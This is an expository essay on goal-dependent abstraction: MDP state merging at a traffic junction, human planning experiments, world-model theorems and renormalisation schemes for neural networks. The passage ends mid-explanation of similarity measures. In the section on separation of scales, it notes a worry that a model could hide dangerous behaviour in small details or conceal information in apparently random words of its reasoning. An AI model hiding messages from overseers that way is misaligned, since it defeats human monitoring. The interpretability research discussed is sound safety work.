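Suppose a driver sees a junction as an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. The traffic light takes up 10 × 10 pixels, or 0.01% of the scene, and a large cloud takes up 400 × 250, or 10%. Coarse-graining the image by averaging the brightness over patches of 100 × 100 pixels leaves 100 numbers. When the light turns green, its pixels change by 50 units in one colour channel, but the average for its patch changes by only 0.5, and shadows and moving leaves can easily change a patch by a unit or two. The cloud is also 50 units brighter than the sky, but it fills about ten patches, so their averages change by up to 50 as it drifts. The averaged image therefore shows where the cloud is, which makes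 no difference to the driver, but not whether the light is red.

Other rules that ignore goals do better than averaging. By Wentworth's criterion, the light counts as an abstraction because its colour affects which cars move, so information about it is available all over the junction. But the cloud also counts, because people can see it from miles away, and the criterion gives the driver no reason to prefer the light.

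### States, actions and rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. The action value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

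Suppose the driver at the junction is a commuter who decides each minute whether to go or wait. The light can be green, red on a timer with two minutes left, red on a timer with one minute left, or red on a sensor that turns it green each minute with probability ½. The cross street is busy or quiet, and the cloud is on the left or the right, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. A green light stays green and the cross street stays as it is, while the cloud drifts at random. Each minute of waiting adds a penalty of 1. Going ends the task, with a penalty of 0 on green, 10 on red if the cross street is quiet, and 100 on red if it is busy. Later penalties are not discounted.

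### Merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought together the main ways of merging the states of such a process. The finest is bisimulation. It puts two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same block if, for every action $a$ and every block $B$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in B}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in B}P(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

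Bisimulation groups two states together only if each action brings the same reward from both and has the same chance of leading to each block of states. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1960 on lumpability, the property of a coarse-graining that turns one Markov chain into another. Bisimulation extends lumpability to include actions and rewards.

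| States share a block if they have the same | Blocks at the junction | What the blocks distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics (bisimulation) | 7 | Green, or which of the three reds and whether the cross street is busy |
| Action values | 5 | Green, or an average wait of one or two minutes and whether the cross street is busy |
| Best action and its value | 3 | Green, or an average wait of one or two minutes |
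| Best action | 2 | Green or red |

Every row leaves out the cloud. Li and colleagues also list a fifth abstraction, between the first two rows, that preserves the action values of every policy.

The sensor light and the timer with two minutes left show how action values differ from bisimulation. Waiting costs 2 on average at either light, so their action values are the same. But after one minute, the timer light is still red, while the sensor light is green half the time, so bisimulation treats them as different states. The next row drops the cross street, because the cross street affects only the cost of running a red light, which this driver never does. The last row also drops the length of the wait.

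According to Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, if an agent plans using the blocks in any row but the last, the resulting policy is also optimal for the original states. Blocks in the last row, which preserve only the best action, can mislead a planner. Suppose one road at a fork leads to a red light with one minute left, and the other leads to a red light with two minutes left. The driver should wait at both lights, so both are grouped as "red", and a planner can't tell which road is quicker.

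Learning from experience is slightly harder because, in the third row, the estimated value of running a two-minute red light may never settle. It depends on how often the cross street has been busy lately. Walsh and colleagues report that the learned policy is still optimal. In their grid world with four variables, preserving the action values required three variables, preserving the best action and its value required two, and preserving only the best action required one. Planning with that one variable gave a suboptimal policy.

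For a given reward, each criterion has a single coarsest partition, unless two actions tie for best. This meets the uniqueness requirement, but someone has to supply the reward. Like causal states, the blocks also depend on exact equality, so a sensor that turned the light green with probability 0.501 would add blocks to the second row. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) note that exact merging doesn't help where no two situations are exactly alike, so they study approximate versions.

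### When the reward changes

Now suppose an ambulance driver arrives at the junction, and each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 15. At a quiet red light, it is better to go and take a penalty of 10. At a busy one, it is better to wait, because the penalty for waiting is 15 or 30 and the penalty for going is 100. An agent that kept only the colour of the light, which was all the commuter needed, couldn't tell these cases apart. Keeping the commuter's action values would have been enough, because they depend on whether the cross street is quiet or busy.

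They would not be enough for a driver who has to be through the junction within a minute or lose 1,000. On a quiet street, the driver should run a red light whose timer has two minutes left, because after a minute's wait it would still be red and the driver would have to run it anyway, for a total cost of 11 instead of 10. At a sensor light, the driver should wait, because waiting costs 1 plus an even chance of another 10, or 6 on average. The partition based on the commuter's action values puts these two lights in the same block.

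Artificial agents have the same problem. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes a method that helps a small model ignore distractions by learning an approximate bisimulation from images. According to the paper, the method discards whatever doesn't affect its one reward, so the agent has to learn a new representation when the reward changes. The paper compares it with DreamerV4, which first learns from unlabelled video without a particular task, but needs a much larger model and much more data.

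### Models that are right only about values

An agent that plans needs a model of what its actions will do. The usual way to learn one is to make its predictions of the next state as accurate as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should be accurate only about what enters the agent's value calculations. The central calculation is the Bellman update, which values a state using the states that might follow it:

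$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is an estimate of how good each state is, γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the actions that policy π might choose and the states $s'$ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a function from those sets.

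A model can be value equivalent to the truth and still be wrong about what will happen. Suppose the commuter's model treats the sensor light as a timer with two minutes left. It predicts that in a minute the timer will show one minute left, a state with a value of −1. In fact, the light will be either green (0) or still red (−2), with equal odds. The average is also −1, so the mistake doesn't affect the commuter's plans. But the driver with a one-minute deadline would conclude from the same model that waiting is pointless, and would run the red light unnecessarily.

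Grimm and colleagues tested the principle on small tasks, including moving through a grid of four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data by acting at random, trained models of limited capacity either to be value-equivalent or to predict the next state, and used each model to find a policy. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightest. They also interpret MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an application of the principle.

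### How people simplify a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) tested whether people keep track of only what their current task requires. Participants moved a dot across an 11 × 11 grid to a goal. Every maze had the same cross of walls in the middle, plus seven other obstacles whose positions varied.

In Ho and colleagues' theory, a person plans with some subset $c$ of the obstacles, called a construal, and then has to follow the plan in the real maze. The value of the construal is

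$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is the utility of following the plan and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step costs 1, and so does each obstacle, so an obstacle is worth including only if leaving it out would cost the person more than one step. Seven obstacles have 128 subsets, and Ho and colleagues calculated the value of every one. From these values, they predicted how likely people were to represent each obstacle.

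In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles into those the model predicted people would represent and the rest. This division matched high and low awareness fairly well (effect size 0.52, large by convention).

A harder test used mazes in which some obstacles affected the best route but were far from it. The obstacles disappeared once participants started to move. Afterwards, 78 of them saw two locations and had to say which had contained an obstacle. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence, even after Ho and colleagues accounted for the answers of control participants, who had either looked at the same patterns without planning or followed a marked trail through the maze. In another version, participants could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it, and the model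 predicted which ones they would look at.

The planning experiments included 825 people and 84,215 observations. Ho and colleagues compared the model with ten other predictors, and it was always the best or second best. An obstacle's distance from the route was a better predictor in the memory tests on the first set of mazes, but the model did best in the mazes designed to separate the two explanations. This is good evidence that people's representations depend on their current goal. Ho and colleagues also registered their predictions in advance, which meets the fourth requirement.

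It is less clear how people find these simplifications. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that calculating exactly how good a simplification is requires comparing it with the full scene, which takes more work than planning with the full scene in the first place. In their model, a person imagines moving towards the goal, looks a little way ahead, and adds an obstacle to the simplified scene only when it is about to get in the way. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data, this model's predictions of which obstacles people looked at correlated with the data at 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original model. In a memory experiment the two models were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.93. In the newer model, the goal still influences what people represent,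 because it directs the imagined route.

An obstacle's position also affects whether people keep track of it, apart from its relevance to their goal. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were aware of one obstacle in a maze tended to be aware of its neighbours, even irrelevant ones. People's representations were closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles were all on one side of the maze.

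Both models also assume that a person starts with a list of obstacles and chooses from it. Neither explains why people see seven obstacles instead of 121 squares or millions of points of light. People apparently divide the scene into objects before they know which ones matter, and a theory of natural abstractions would have to explain this step.

### Adding goals to the junction

An agent that will have many goals, or doesn't yet know its goals, has a reason to keep variables that its current task doesn't need. We can see how many by adding drivers to the junction one at a time and finding the coarsest partition that lets all of them choose the best action.

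| Driver added | Cost of waiting a minute | New distinction | Blocks needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 1 | Green or red | 2 |
| Ambulance driver | 15 | At red, whether the cross street is busy | 3 |
| Courier | 7 | At a quiet red, whether the timer has one minute left | 4 |
| Someone fleeing a flood | 70 | The same at a busy red | 5 |
| Driver with a one-minute deadline | 1, plus 1,000 for missing the deadline | At red, whether a longer wait is on a timer or a sensor | 7 |

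For example, the courier should wait at a quiet red light with one minute left, since 7 is less than 10, but should run either of the other two. The five drivers together need seven blocks, the same ones as in the commuter's bisimulation. Even a commuter who needed only the colour of the light would have to preserve the dynamics to be ready for these other goals. Adding a passenger who wants to photograph the cloud whenever it is on the left raises the number of blocks to 14. Adding another who must record whether the cross street is busy, even when the light is green, raises it to 16, and then no states can be merged.

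The number of blocks needed depends more on how varied the goals are than on how many there are. Any driver whose penalty for waiting is below 5 a minute should wait at every red light, so adding a thousand more such drivers would still require only two blocks.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and value functions leaves fewer models value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model remains. With 17 states (including the end of the trip) and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 544 free numbers. If the set of policies covers both actions, each additional independent value function lowers the upper bound on how many remain free by 34, and 17 independent functions determine the whole table. Walsh and colleagues' method for reusing abstractions similarly keeps a variable for future tasks if it was relevant in any earlier one.

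### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Someone who knows the agent's goals and sees its choices can work out the model.

The junction shows why this is possible. Suppose the driver with the one-minute deadline is at a quiet red light, and $p$ is the probability that the light will be green in a minute. If the fine for running the light is $c$, going now costs $c$ and waiting costs $1 + (1-p)c$ on average, so the driver should wait if $c$ is more than $1/p$. An observer can vary the fine and see where the driver's choice changes. If it changes at a fine of 2, the driver is acting as if $p$ were ½. An observer would learn much less from a commuter who always waits at red lights. The original theorem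 assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't.

Wentworth makes a related argument in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* about an agent that stores a summary of its observations before it learns which game it will play. If the possible games are varied enough, the summary must distinguish any two observations that lead to different probabilities for the state of the system, but it can merge the rest.

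These results are a strong reason to expect capable general agents to agree about how the world works, but a weaker reason to expect them to share abstractions. The 2025 theorem recovers the transition probabilities between states that somebody has already defined, and Wentworth's argument applies only once someone has specified which system the games are about. More importantly, an agent that prepared for every goal at the junction would have to keep track of all 16 states. With less memory, it would face the same choice as the one-bit agent in the last section, and would need to know how much each goal matters.

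### Keeping a store and choosing from it

One compromise is to keep a fairly general store of concepts and use only a few of them for each task. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each candidate concept for the store by how much it would increase the agent's future ability to build models and make plans, and removing concepts that turn out to be unreliable, redundant or useful for only one task.

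They compared this rule with the choices of 70 people, who had to discover how the temperature, colour and weight of several flasks affected one another. At each step, participants could observe the flasks at a coarse, medium or fine level of detail, and the finer levels were noisier. The medium level was enough for the goals in the experiment. Participants chose it 43% of the time, compared with 38% for fine and 19% for coarse, and its share rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. The new rule predicted these choices better than a rule that maximised information about the flasks. People who chose the medium level more often also achieved more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24). The experiment can't show how much detail people would choose if the finer levels were no noisier.

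An agent with this kind of store can ignore a variable for one task without losing it for the next. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* divides a large task into smaller ones, each with its own abstraction. In its example, someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen doesn't need to think about where the car is. The same person will need to know where the car is when they leave for work.

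## Does a neural network have a scale to coarse-grain along?

The spins in a chain come in order, so "drop every second spin" is a clear instruction, but the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Each unit, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes a function of the result to the next layer. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs the same. A layer of 500 neurons therefore has 500! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,135 digits, and changing the ordering almost always changes which neurons are removed by dropping every second one.

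Renormalising a neural network requires a substitute for distance. The choice of substitute determines which details count as fine, and so which ones the coarse-graining discards first.

### From a resemblance to a theorem

A deep network looks a bit like a series of renormalisation steps. An image classifier turns a million pixels into one label, and its later layers tend to respond to larger and more abstract patterns. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab made the comparison mathematical using restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a visible layer that holds the data and a hidden layer that helps reproduce the data's probability distribution. In their mapping, the hidden neurons are the block spins and training determines the blocking rule. Stacking several machines corresponds to renormalising several times.

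Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick objected in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* that renormalisation is more like supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers, because a physicist decides beforehand to keep the long-distance behaviour. A network that only learns to reproduce its data is given no such instruction. Mehta and Schwab replied that the objection was based on a misunderstanding of the kind of renormalisation they had used. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's domino experiment gives the objection some support, since small networks that learned only to reproduce the coverings missed the variables that matter at long distances.

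Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, make a stronger claim, that training is equivalent to renormalisation for certain data. They consider fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and data with the distribution

$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_r \theta_r \Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big)^r\Big)$$

The parameters $\theta_r$ act as couplings. Gong and Xia prove that as training approaches its optimum, the matching parameters for the last hidden layer approach the fixed point that renormalisation would reach from the original $\theta_r$. They had already proved a version of this result for the Ising chain, where the coupling falls to zero, as it does under decimation.

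The theorem assumes that the fixed point exists and that the correlations in the network's output stay invariant through training in the way the equations of renormalisation require. Much of the result depends on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming that training acts like renormalisation. The theorem then shows that both reach the same fixed point. Gong and Xia don't show that ordinary training runs satisfy that assumption. The data also have little structure for the network to find, because the distribution depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so no input is closer to one neighbour than to another. The conclusion is about the parameters of a distribution and doesn't establish which variables the network has kept.

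### What a scheme for networks would need

Greenspan and colleagues propose a more cautious agenda, which they call scale-aware interpretability. It would use renormalisation to design better tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. They don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense, and they see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points like those of magnets.

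The agenda separates two kinds of coarse-graining. A network performs implicit renormalisation as it learns and runs, for example when a classifier recognises a cat regardless of the exact position of its whiskers. An analyst performs explicit renormalisation afterwards, for example by grouping the network's neurons into clusters. Greenspan and colleagues want the explicit kind to be guided by the implicit kind. If an analyst's tool makes finer distinctions than the network ever learned, the extra detail is an artifact of the tool.

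An explicit coarse-graining scheme needs a set of features that an analyst can compute from the network's inputs, weights or activity. It also needs a scale with a cutoff, and at least one large-scale observable with an error budget, such as task accuracy or a measure of unsafe behaviour. It should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their contribution to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out.

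The agenda doesn't try to meet the first requirement, because someone has to choose the observable. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that "relevance is not an absolute notion". Whether a feature matters can depend on the scale or the class of behaviours. The observable also determines when to stop coarse-graining. A physicist can coarse-grain a magnet until it reaches a fixed point, but Greenspan and colleagues expect that endlessly coarse-graining a network would leave only noise, so they would stop at the scale where somebody measures its behaviour.

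They want a guarantee of separation of scales, meaning that, given the coarse description, no change to the discarded features can alter the observable by more than a stated amount ε. This is much harder to establish than a small average effect. Suppose an analyst discards 10,000 features, each of which shifts some output up or down by 0.001. If the features vary independently, their combined effect is typically about 0.1. If all the shifts are in the same direction, it is 10. A test on ordinary inputs would probably show only the smaller number, but the larger one matters if a model can hide dangerous behaviour in small details. They worry, for example, that a model could conceal information in apparently random words of its written reasoning. They think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable, but would ideally like a strict one.

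In physics, locality usually provides such bounds, because short-range interactions limit how far a small fluctuation can spread. Even there, ranking couplings by whether they shrink under coarse-graining can mislead, because some that shrink still affect the large-scale results. Physicists call these couplings dangerously irrelevant, and setting them to zero gives the wrong answer. Greenspan and colleagues list such couplings as one way for a scheme to fail on networks. They suggest starting with artificial data that have a known hierarchy, to check whether a scheme recovers it.

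### Four candidate scales

The noise level in a diffusion model, a network that generates images, is the most convincing candidate. During training, a computer adds noise to real pictures in many small steps, and the network learns to undo each step. Textures and edges disappear first, while the overall composition survives much longer, so the noise level orders details from fine to coarse. The relevant features are then those that remain predictive at many noise levels. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the match with physics is incomplete. A flow in physics describes how the description of a system in equilibrium changes with scale, whereas a diffusion model adds and removes noise in individual samples. The scale also comes from the training method, so most other networks don't have it.

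Noise hides weak patterns, which may still be important. A pattern is hidden once the noise in each pixel is much larger than the pattern's brightness multiplied by the square root of the number of pixels it covers. The traffic light in the last section covers 100 pixels and changes by 50 units, so this product is 500. The cloud also changes by 50 units but covers 100,000 pixels, so its product is about 15,800. Noise of 2,000 units per pixel therefore hides the colour of the light but leaves the cloud easy to detect.

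In a language model, the scale could be the length of a stretch of text. The topic, the speaker and the emotional tone often stay the same for pages, while grammar changes from word to word. An analyst could average the model's activity over ten words, then a hundred, and so on, to discard individual words and keep the topic. But nobody trains language models to coarse-grain in this way, so their internal hierarchy may follow a different scale. Averaging also fails whenever a single word matters. A "not" in a 500-word contract makes up only 0.2% of the average, but it reverses what someone has agreed to. Distance in the text also doesn't limit which words can interact, because most language models use attention, a mechanism that directly combines information from distant parts of the text. A name on the first page can therefore directly affect an answer fifty pages later.

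The third candidate comes from a network's kernel, a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. One common kernel is the covariance between the network's outputs for the two inputs across many random choices of weights. Another, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. In certain limits of infinite width, these kernels fully determine how a network behaves. Each kernel has modes, which are independent patterns across the possible inputs, and each mode has an eigenvalue. For the first kernel, the eigenvalue measures how much the outputs of random networks vary along that pattern, and for the second it measures how fast training learns the pattern. Coarse-graining removes the modes with small eigenvalues, so inputs that differ only in those modes look identical.

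A pattern with a small eigenvalue is hard to learn, but an agent may still need it. When there are many switches, a typical example is whether an odd number of them are on, which is the same kind of variable as the nanomachine's mode. The two kernels can also rank patterns differently. In the limit where the theory is exact, the neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training, but real networks often change their features as they learn.

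The last candidate is the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which the analyst sets. In a small dictionary, one feature may respond to scientists in general. A larger dictionary may have separate features for Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and Maria Goeppert-Mayer, so reducing the size discards the distinctions between them. But larger dictionaries don't always divide the features of smaller ones into finer partitions, because a general feature can stop responding to cases that a more specific one covers. For example, "scientist" may no longer include Einstein. Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries. The newer Matryoshka autoencoders learn features at several levels, partly to deal with such problems.

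Greenspan and colleagues treat dictionary size as a setting that influences the result, like a network's width or learning rate, rather than as a scale in its own right. They suspect that a single natural scale, if one exists, would combine several of the candidates.

### Two warnings from physics

Even when a system has an obvious notion of distance, coarse-graining can produce a useless description. Dropping alternate spins from a square grid is exact, but it creates couplings over longer and longer distances. Greenspan and colleagues point out that a physicist can delete these couplings by hand, but the result no longer preserves the observables exactly.

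Dropping the weaker couplings can cause serious errors. If the magnet starts at its critical coupling of 0.44, one round of coarse-graining leaves a coupling of 0.27 between the new nearest neighbours, 0.14 between diagonal neighbours and −0.04 among groups of four. If a physicist keeps only the nearest-neighbour coupling and repeats the calculation, it shrinks every time, whatever its starting value. The physicist would wrongly conclude that a two-dimensional magnet can never become ordered. Adding the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one restores the phase transition, but at 0.51 instead of 0.44. An analyst who simplifies a neural network by deleting its weak connections runs the same risk, and has no exact solution to check the result against.

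The other warning is that a procedure can be local in one description of a system and not in another. For example, we earlier described a magnet by a single spin and a record of which neighbouring pairs agree. In a chain of 1,000 spins, changing the entry for the middle pair flips all 500 spins to its right.

The two-dimensional Ising model has less obvious alternative descriptions. In one, the variables behave like fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. At the critical temperature, a physicist can coarse-grain this version by averaging over short distances, which is a natural, local procedure. According to Greenspan and colleagues, the procedure is still a valid renormalisation when translated back into spins and leads to the same large-scale behaviour, but it is inherently non-local.

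The choice of coarse-graining scheme hardly matters for critical exponents, and Greenspan and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that many schemes give the same limit. But it matters a lot for choosing variables. An analyst can describe a network by its neurons, by combinations of neurons or by the features of an autoencoder, and doesn't know in which description the computation is local. The wrong choice could give accurate predictions about blocks that nobody can interpret. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that Wentworth's results depend on the starting variables. Their objection therefore applies to networks too, and Wentworth's reply that physics is local helps less there.

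### Adding a rescaling step to a wide network

Removing weak modes is only the coarse-graining half of renormalisation. The other half, rescaling, is needed to classify couplings as relevant or irrelevant. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) add rescaling for networks wide enough to be nearly Gaussian. They acknowledge that machine learning has no standard notion of scale, and use the kernel's eigenvalues to define one.

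They number the modes from strongest to weakest and assume that the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as they approximately do for many real datasets. With $P$ training examples, the network learns a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + \kappa/P}$$

of whatever the correct answers contain along mode $k$. Here κ sets the strength of the regularisation, which holds the network back from fitting its data too closely. Their simulations use $\alpha = 0.2$ and κ of about 4. If $\lambda_k = k^{-1.2}$, a network with 1,000 examples learns 94% of mode 10, 50% of mode 100 and 13% of mode 500. Mode 100 is therefore a natural place for a cutoff, because the network has learned little about the modes far beyond it. With 500 examples, the halfway point falls to mode 56.

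One round of renormalisation might remove modes 501 to 1,000 and then stretch the numbering, so that mode 500 becomes mode 1,000. This works because the eigenvalues follow a power law. Doubling every mode's number changes them all by the same factor, which a change in the units of the network's output can absorb. The ratio $P/\kappa$ then grows by a factor of $2^{1+\alpha}$, or 2.3, each time the number of modes halves. In the terms used for magnets, the ratio is a relevant coupling with an exponent of $1+\alpha$.

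Real networks are not exactly Gaussian. A finite width, or a different way of scoring errors, adds an interaction involving the fourth power of the network's error, with a coupling called $U$. In the simplest case that Peraza Coppola and colleagues consider, the usual rules of physics give $U$ an exponent of $2(1+\alpha)$, or 2.4. But the interaction ties together pairs of factors from the same mode, and the modes are separate rather than continuous, so some of its effects grow more slowly, with exponents as low as 1.4. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the single exponent with a range, called a scaling interval. The whole range is above zero, so $U$ is relevant, and its effects grow by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 per halving.

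This result is very different from the one for magnets, where almost every coupling is irrelevant. In the network theory, an interaction can be irrelevant only if it gives extra weight to the weak modes. Most changes someone might make to the network would grow under coarse-graining.

Universality appears here when there is plenty of data. The flow stops at the boundary between the modes that the network can learn and those it can't. More examples move that boundary towards the weaker modes, which leaves fewer rounds for $U$ to grow. Two networks with different values of $U$ therefore become more alike as their training sets grow, and both slowly approach the Gaussian limit. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the differences may still be significant at any realistic amount of data.

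They tested the theory by simulating a system with 1,000 examples and another with 500. With the same settings, the smaller system made larger errors. They then used the flow equations to calculate new values of κ and $U$ that would place the smaller system on the same renormalisation path as the larger one. With those values, the two systems' errors matched on each of the 500 modes they shared. Earlier comparisons between networks and renormalisation mostly lacked quantitative predictions like this one.

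The test depends on strong regularisation, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this form of transfer artificial. Their approximation makes the errors on training data and new data identical, so it can't describe a network that memorises its examples. It also applies only near the fixed-kernel limit, so it doesn't cover a network whose kernel changes a lot as it learns new features.

Once someone chooses the kernel's eigenvalues as the scale, the network's design and the data determine the modes uniquely, unless two eigenvalues are equal. That comes close to meeting the second requirement. The theory includes no test of whether the strong modes are the ones that matter for a given purpose. If a rare but dangerous behaviour depended on mode 500, the network in the example would already have learned 13% of that mode, but a cutoff at mode 100 would discard it.

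### Five hundred neurons in a row

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) renormalise the neurons themselves. They study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Their networks learn to add two numbers modulo 97, which works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. Each network has 500 hidden neurons and trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums. In all 30 runs, accuracy on the other half reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. This accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which Chen and colleagues treat as the critical point.

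To give the neurons positions, they first measure how strongly each pair interacts. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the squares of all the weights into and out of neuron $i$. The coupling between two neurons is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}$$

where the loss is the network's error on its training data. Two neurons have a strong coupling if they respond to the same examples and have similar effects on the output. Chen and colleagues then assign each neuron a coordinate $v_i$ so as to minimise

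$$\sum_{i<j} |J_{ij}|\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

with the average and overall spread of the coordinates fixed. This puts strongly coupled neurons close together. They keep only the order of the coordinates, which gives a chain of 500 equally spaced neurons, and repeat the procedure for every network and epoch they examine.

The chain is only weakly local. The closest 2.5% of pairs have an average coupling 2.1 times that of the farthest 2.5%, but in an Ising chain, spins that aren't neighbours have no direct coupling. If a neuron's two neighbours are typical of the closest pairs, they contribute less than 1% of its total coupling. The decay with distance disappears when Chen and colleagues put the neurons in random order. A stricter control would shuffle the couplings and then apply the same ordering method, because a method that places strongly coupled neurons next to each other is likely to produce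 some decay even from noise.

The blocking step merges adjacent pairs of neurons, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. A block's variable is the average of its two values of $s_i$, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons. Chen and colleagues calculate the average coupling strength between nearest neighbours and between second neighbours, before and after blocking, for 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. They then fit a linear rule for how small changes in these two averages carry over to the blocks. Changes grow by factors of 1.57 and 1.62 in the rule's two independent directions, so both directions are relevant, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.69.

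Chen and colleagues use the usual formulas for a one-dimensional magnet to calculate five other exponents from these two, and compare the results with direct measurements. Training time corresponds to temperature, weight decay to the magnetic field, and the sum of all the $s_i$ to the magnetisation.

| What the exponent describes | From blocking | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| How the loss varies between runs before the transition | 0.556 | 0.549 |
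| How the sum of the $s_i$ changes after it | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| How that sum varies between runs after it | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| How the transition sharpens for larger problems | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| How the sum responds to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The values agree to within 10%, which is impressive for such a simple calculation. But the middle column contains only two independent numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than five independent matches would be. The fourth row also uses the modulus, 97 in the main experiment, as the size of the problem, although the blocking reduced the number of neurons.

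The fit depends on very little data. It gives each of the 65 combinations a weight that falls off quickly away from the critical point, and five of them carry about 97% of the total. The fit determines three numbers for each of the two couplings, mostly from those five combinations. One of the growth factors is also negative, so a change reverses direction with every round. Chen and colleagues attribute this to tracking only two couplings and calculate the exponent from the factor's absolute value. They did only one round of blocking, so they haven't checked whether the same rule would take 250 blocks to 125.

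Another problem is that the rescaling depends on how a block's variable is defined. Chen and colleagues use the average of the block's two neurons. If they had used the sum, which is how they define the magnetisation of the whole network, every coupling between blocks would be four times smaller. The growth factors would be 0.39 and 0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. An Ising spin avoids this ambiguity because it is always +1 or −1. With continuous variables, physicists choose the units so that a fixed point exists, but Chen and colleagues don't show that blocking leaves the couplings at their critical point unchanged. If they justified averaging by the match between its exponents and the direct measurements, they would be using the measurements to help choose the convention, and the match would be weaker support for the method. Ruetsche's worry that rescaling can determine what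 counts as relevant applies more clearly here than in particle physics.

The grokking study tracked only two couplings, so even if both directions are relevant, the calculation doesn't identify anything an analyst could ignore. In a magnet, only two of infinitely many couplings are relevant. To find a similar simplification, someone would have to track more couplings and show that the additional ones shrink.

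The blocks also may not correspond to anything the network computes with. Each block records the size of two neurons' weights, not what those neurons respond to. Earlier studies of modular addition found that trained networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combine the waves to get the answer, so a neuron's frequency is probably the variable an analyst would most want to recover. Neurons with the same frequency respond to similar examples, so they may well end up close together on the chain, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

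## Do separately trained models arrive at the same variables?

If a theory of abstraction singles out one set of variables, then networks that model the same world well should tend to find those variables, whatever their design or starting weights. Wentworth's claim about convergence is a prediction of this kind. If separately trained networks used unrelated variables, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Agreement would be weaker evidence for it, because networks that learn from similar data by similar methods might agree even if the claim were false.

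### Two measures of similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and look at how similarly their layers represent them. Each input produces a list of numbers in a layer, one for each neuron's activity, which gives the position of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The arrangement of these points is the layer's representation of the inputs. Researchers compare these arrangements because they can't match the networks neuron by neuron when the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size.

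One measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in network A and in network B, and calculates the average fraction that they share. If $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$, then for $n$ inputs

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i \big|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)\big|$$

The other common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, starts with a table $S$ for each network. An entry $S_{ij}$ says how similarly the network treats inputs $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average activity. CKA compares the two tables as a whole:

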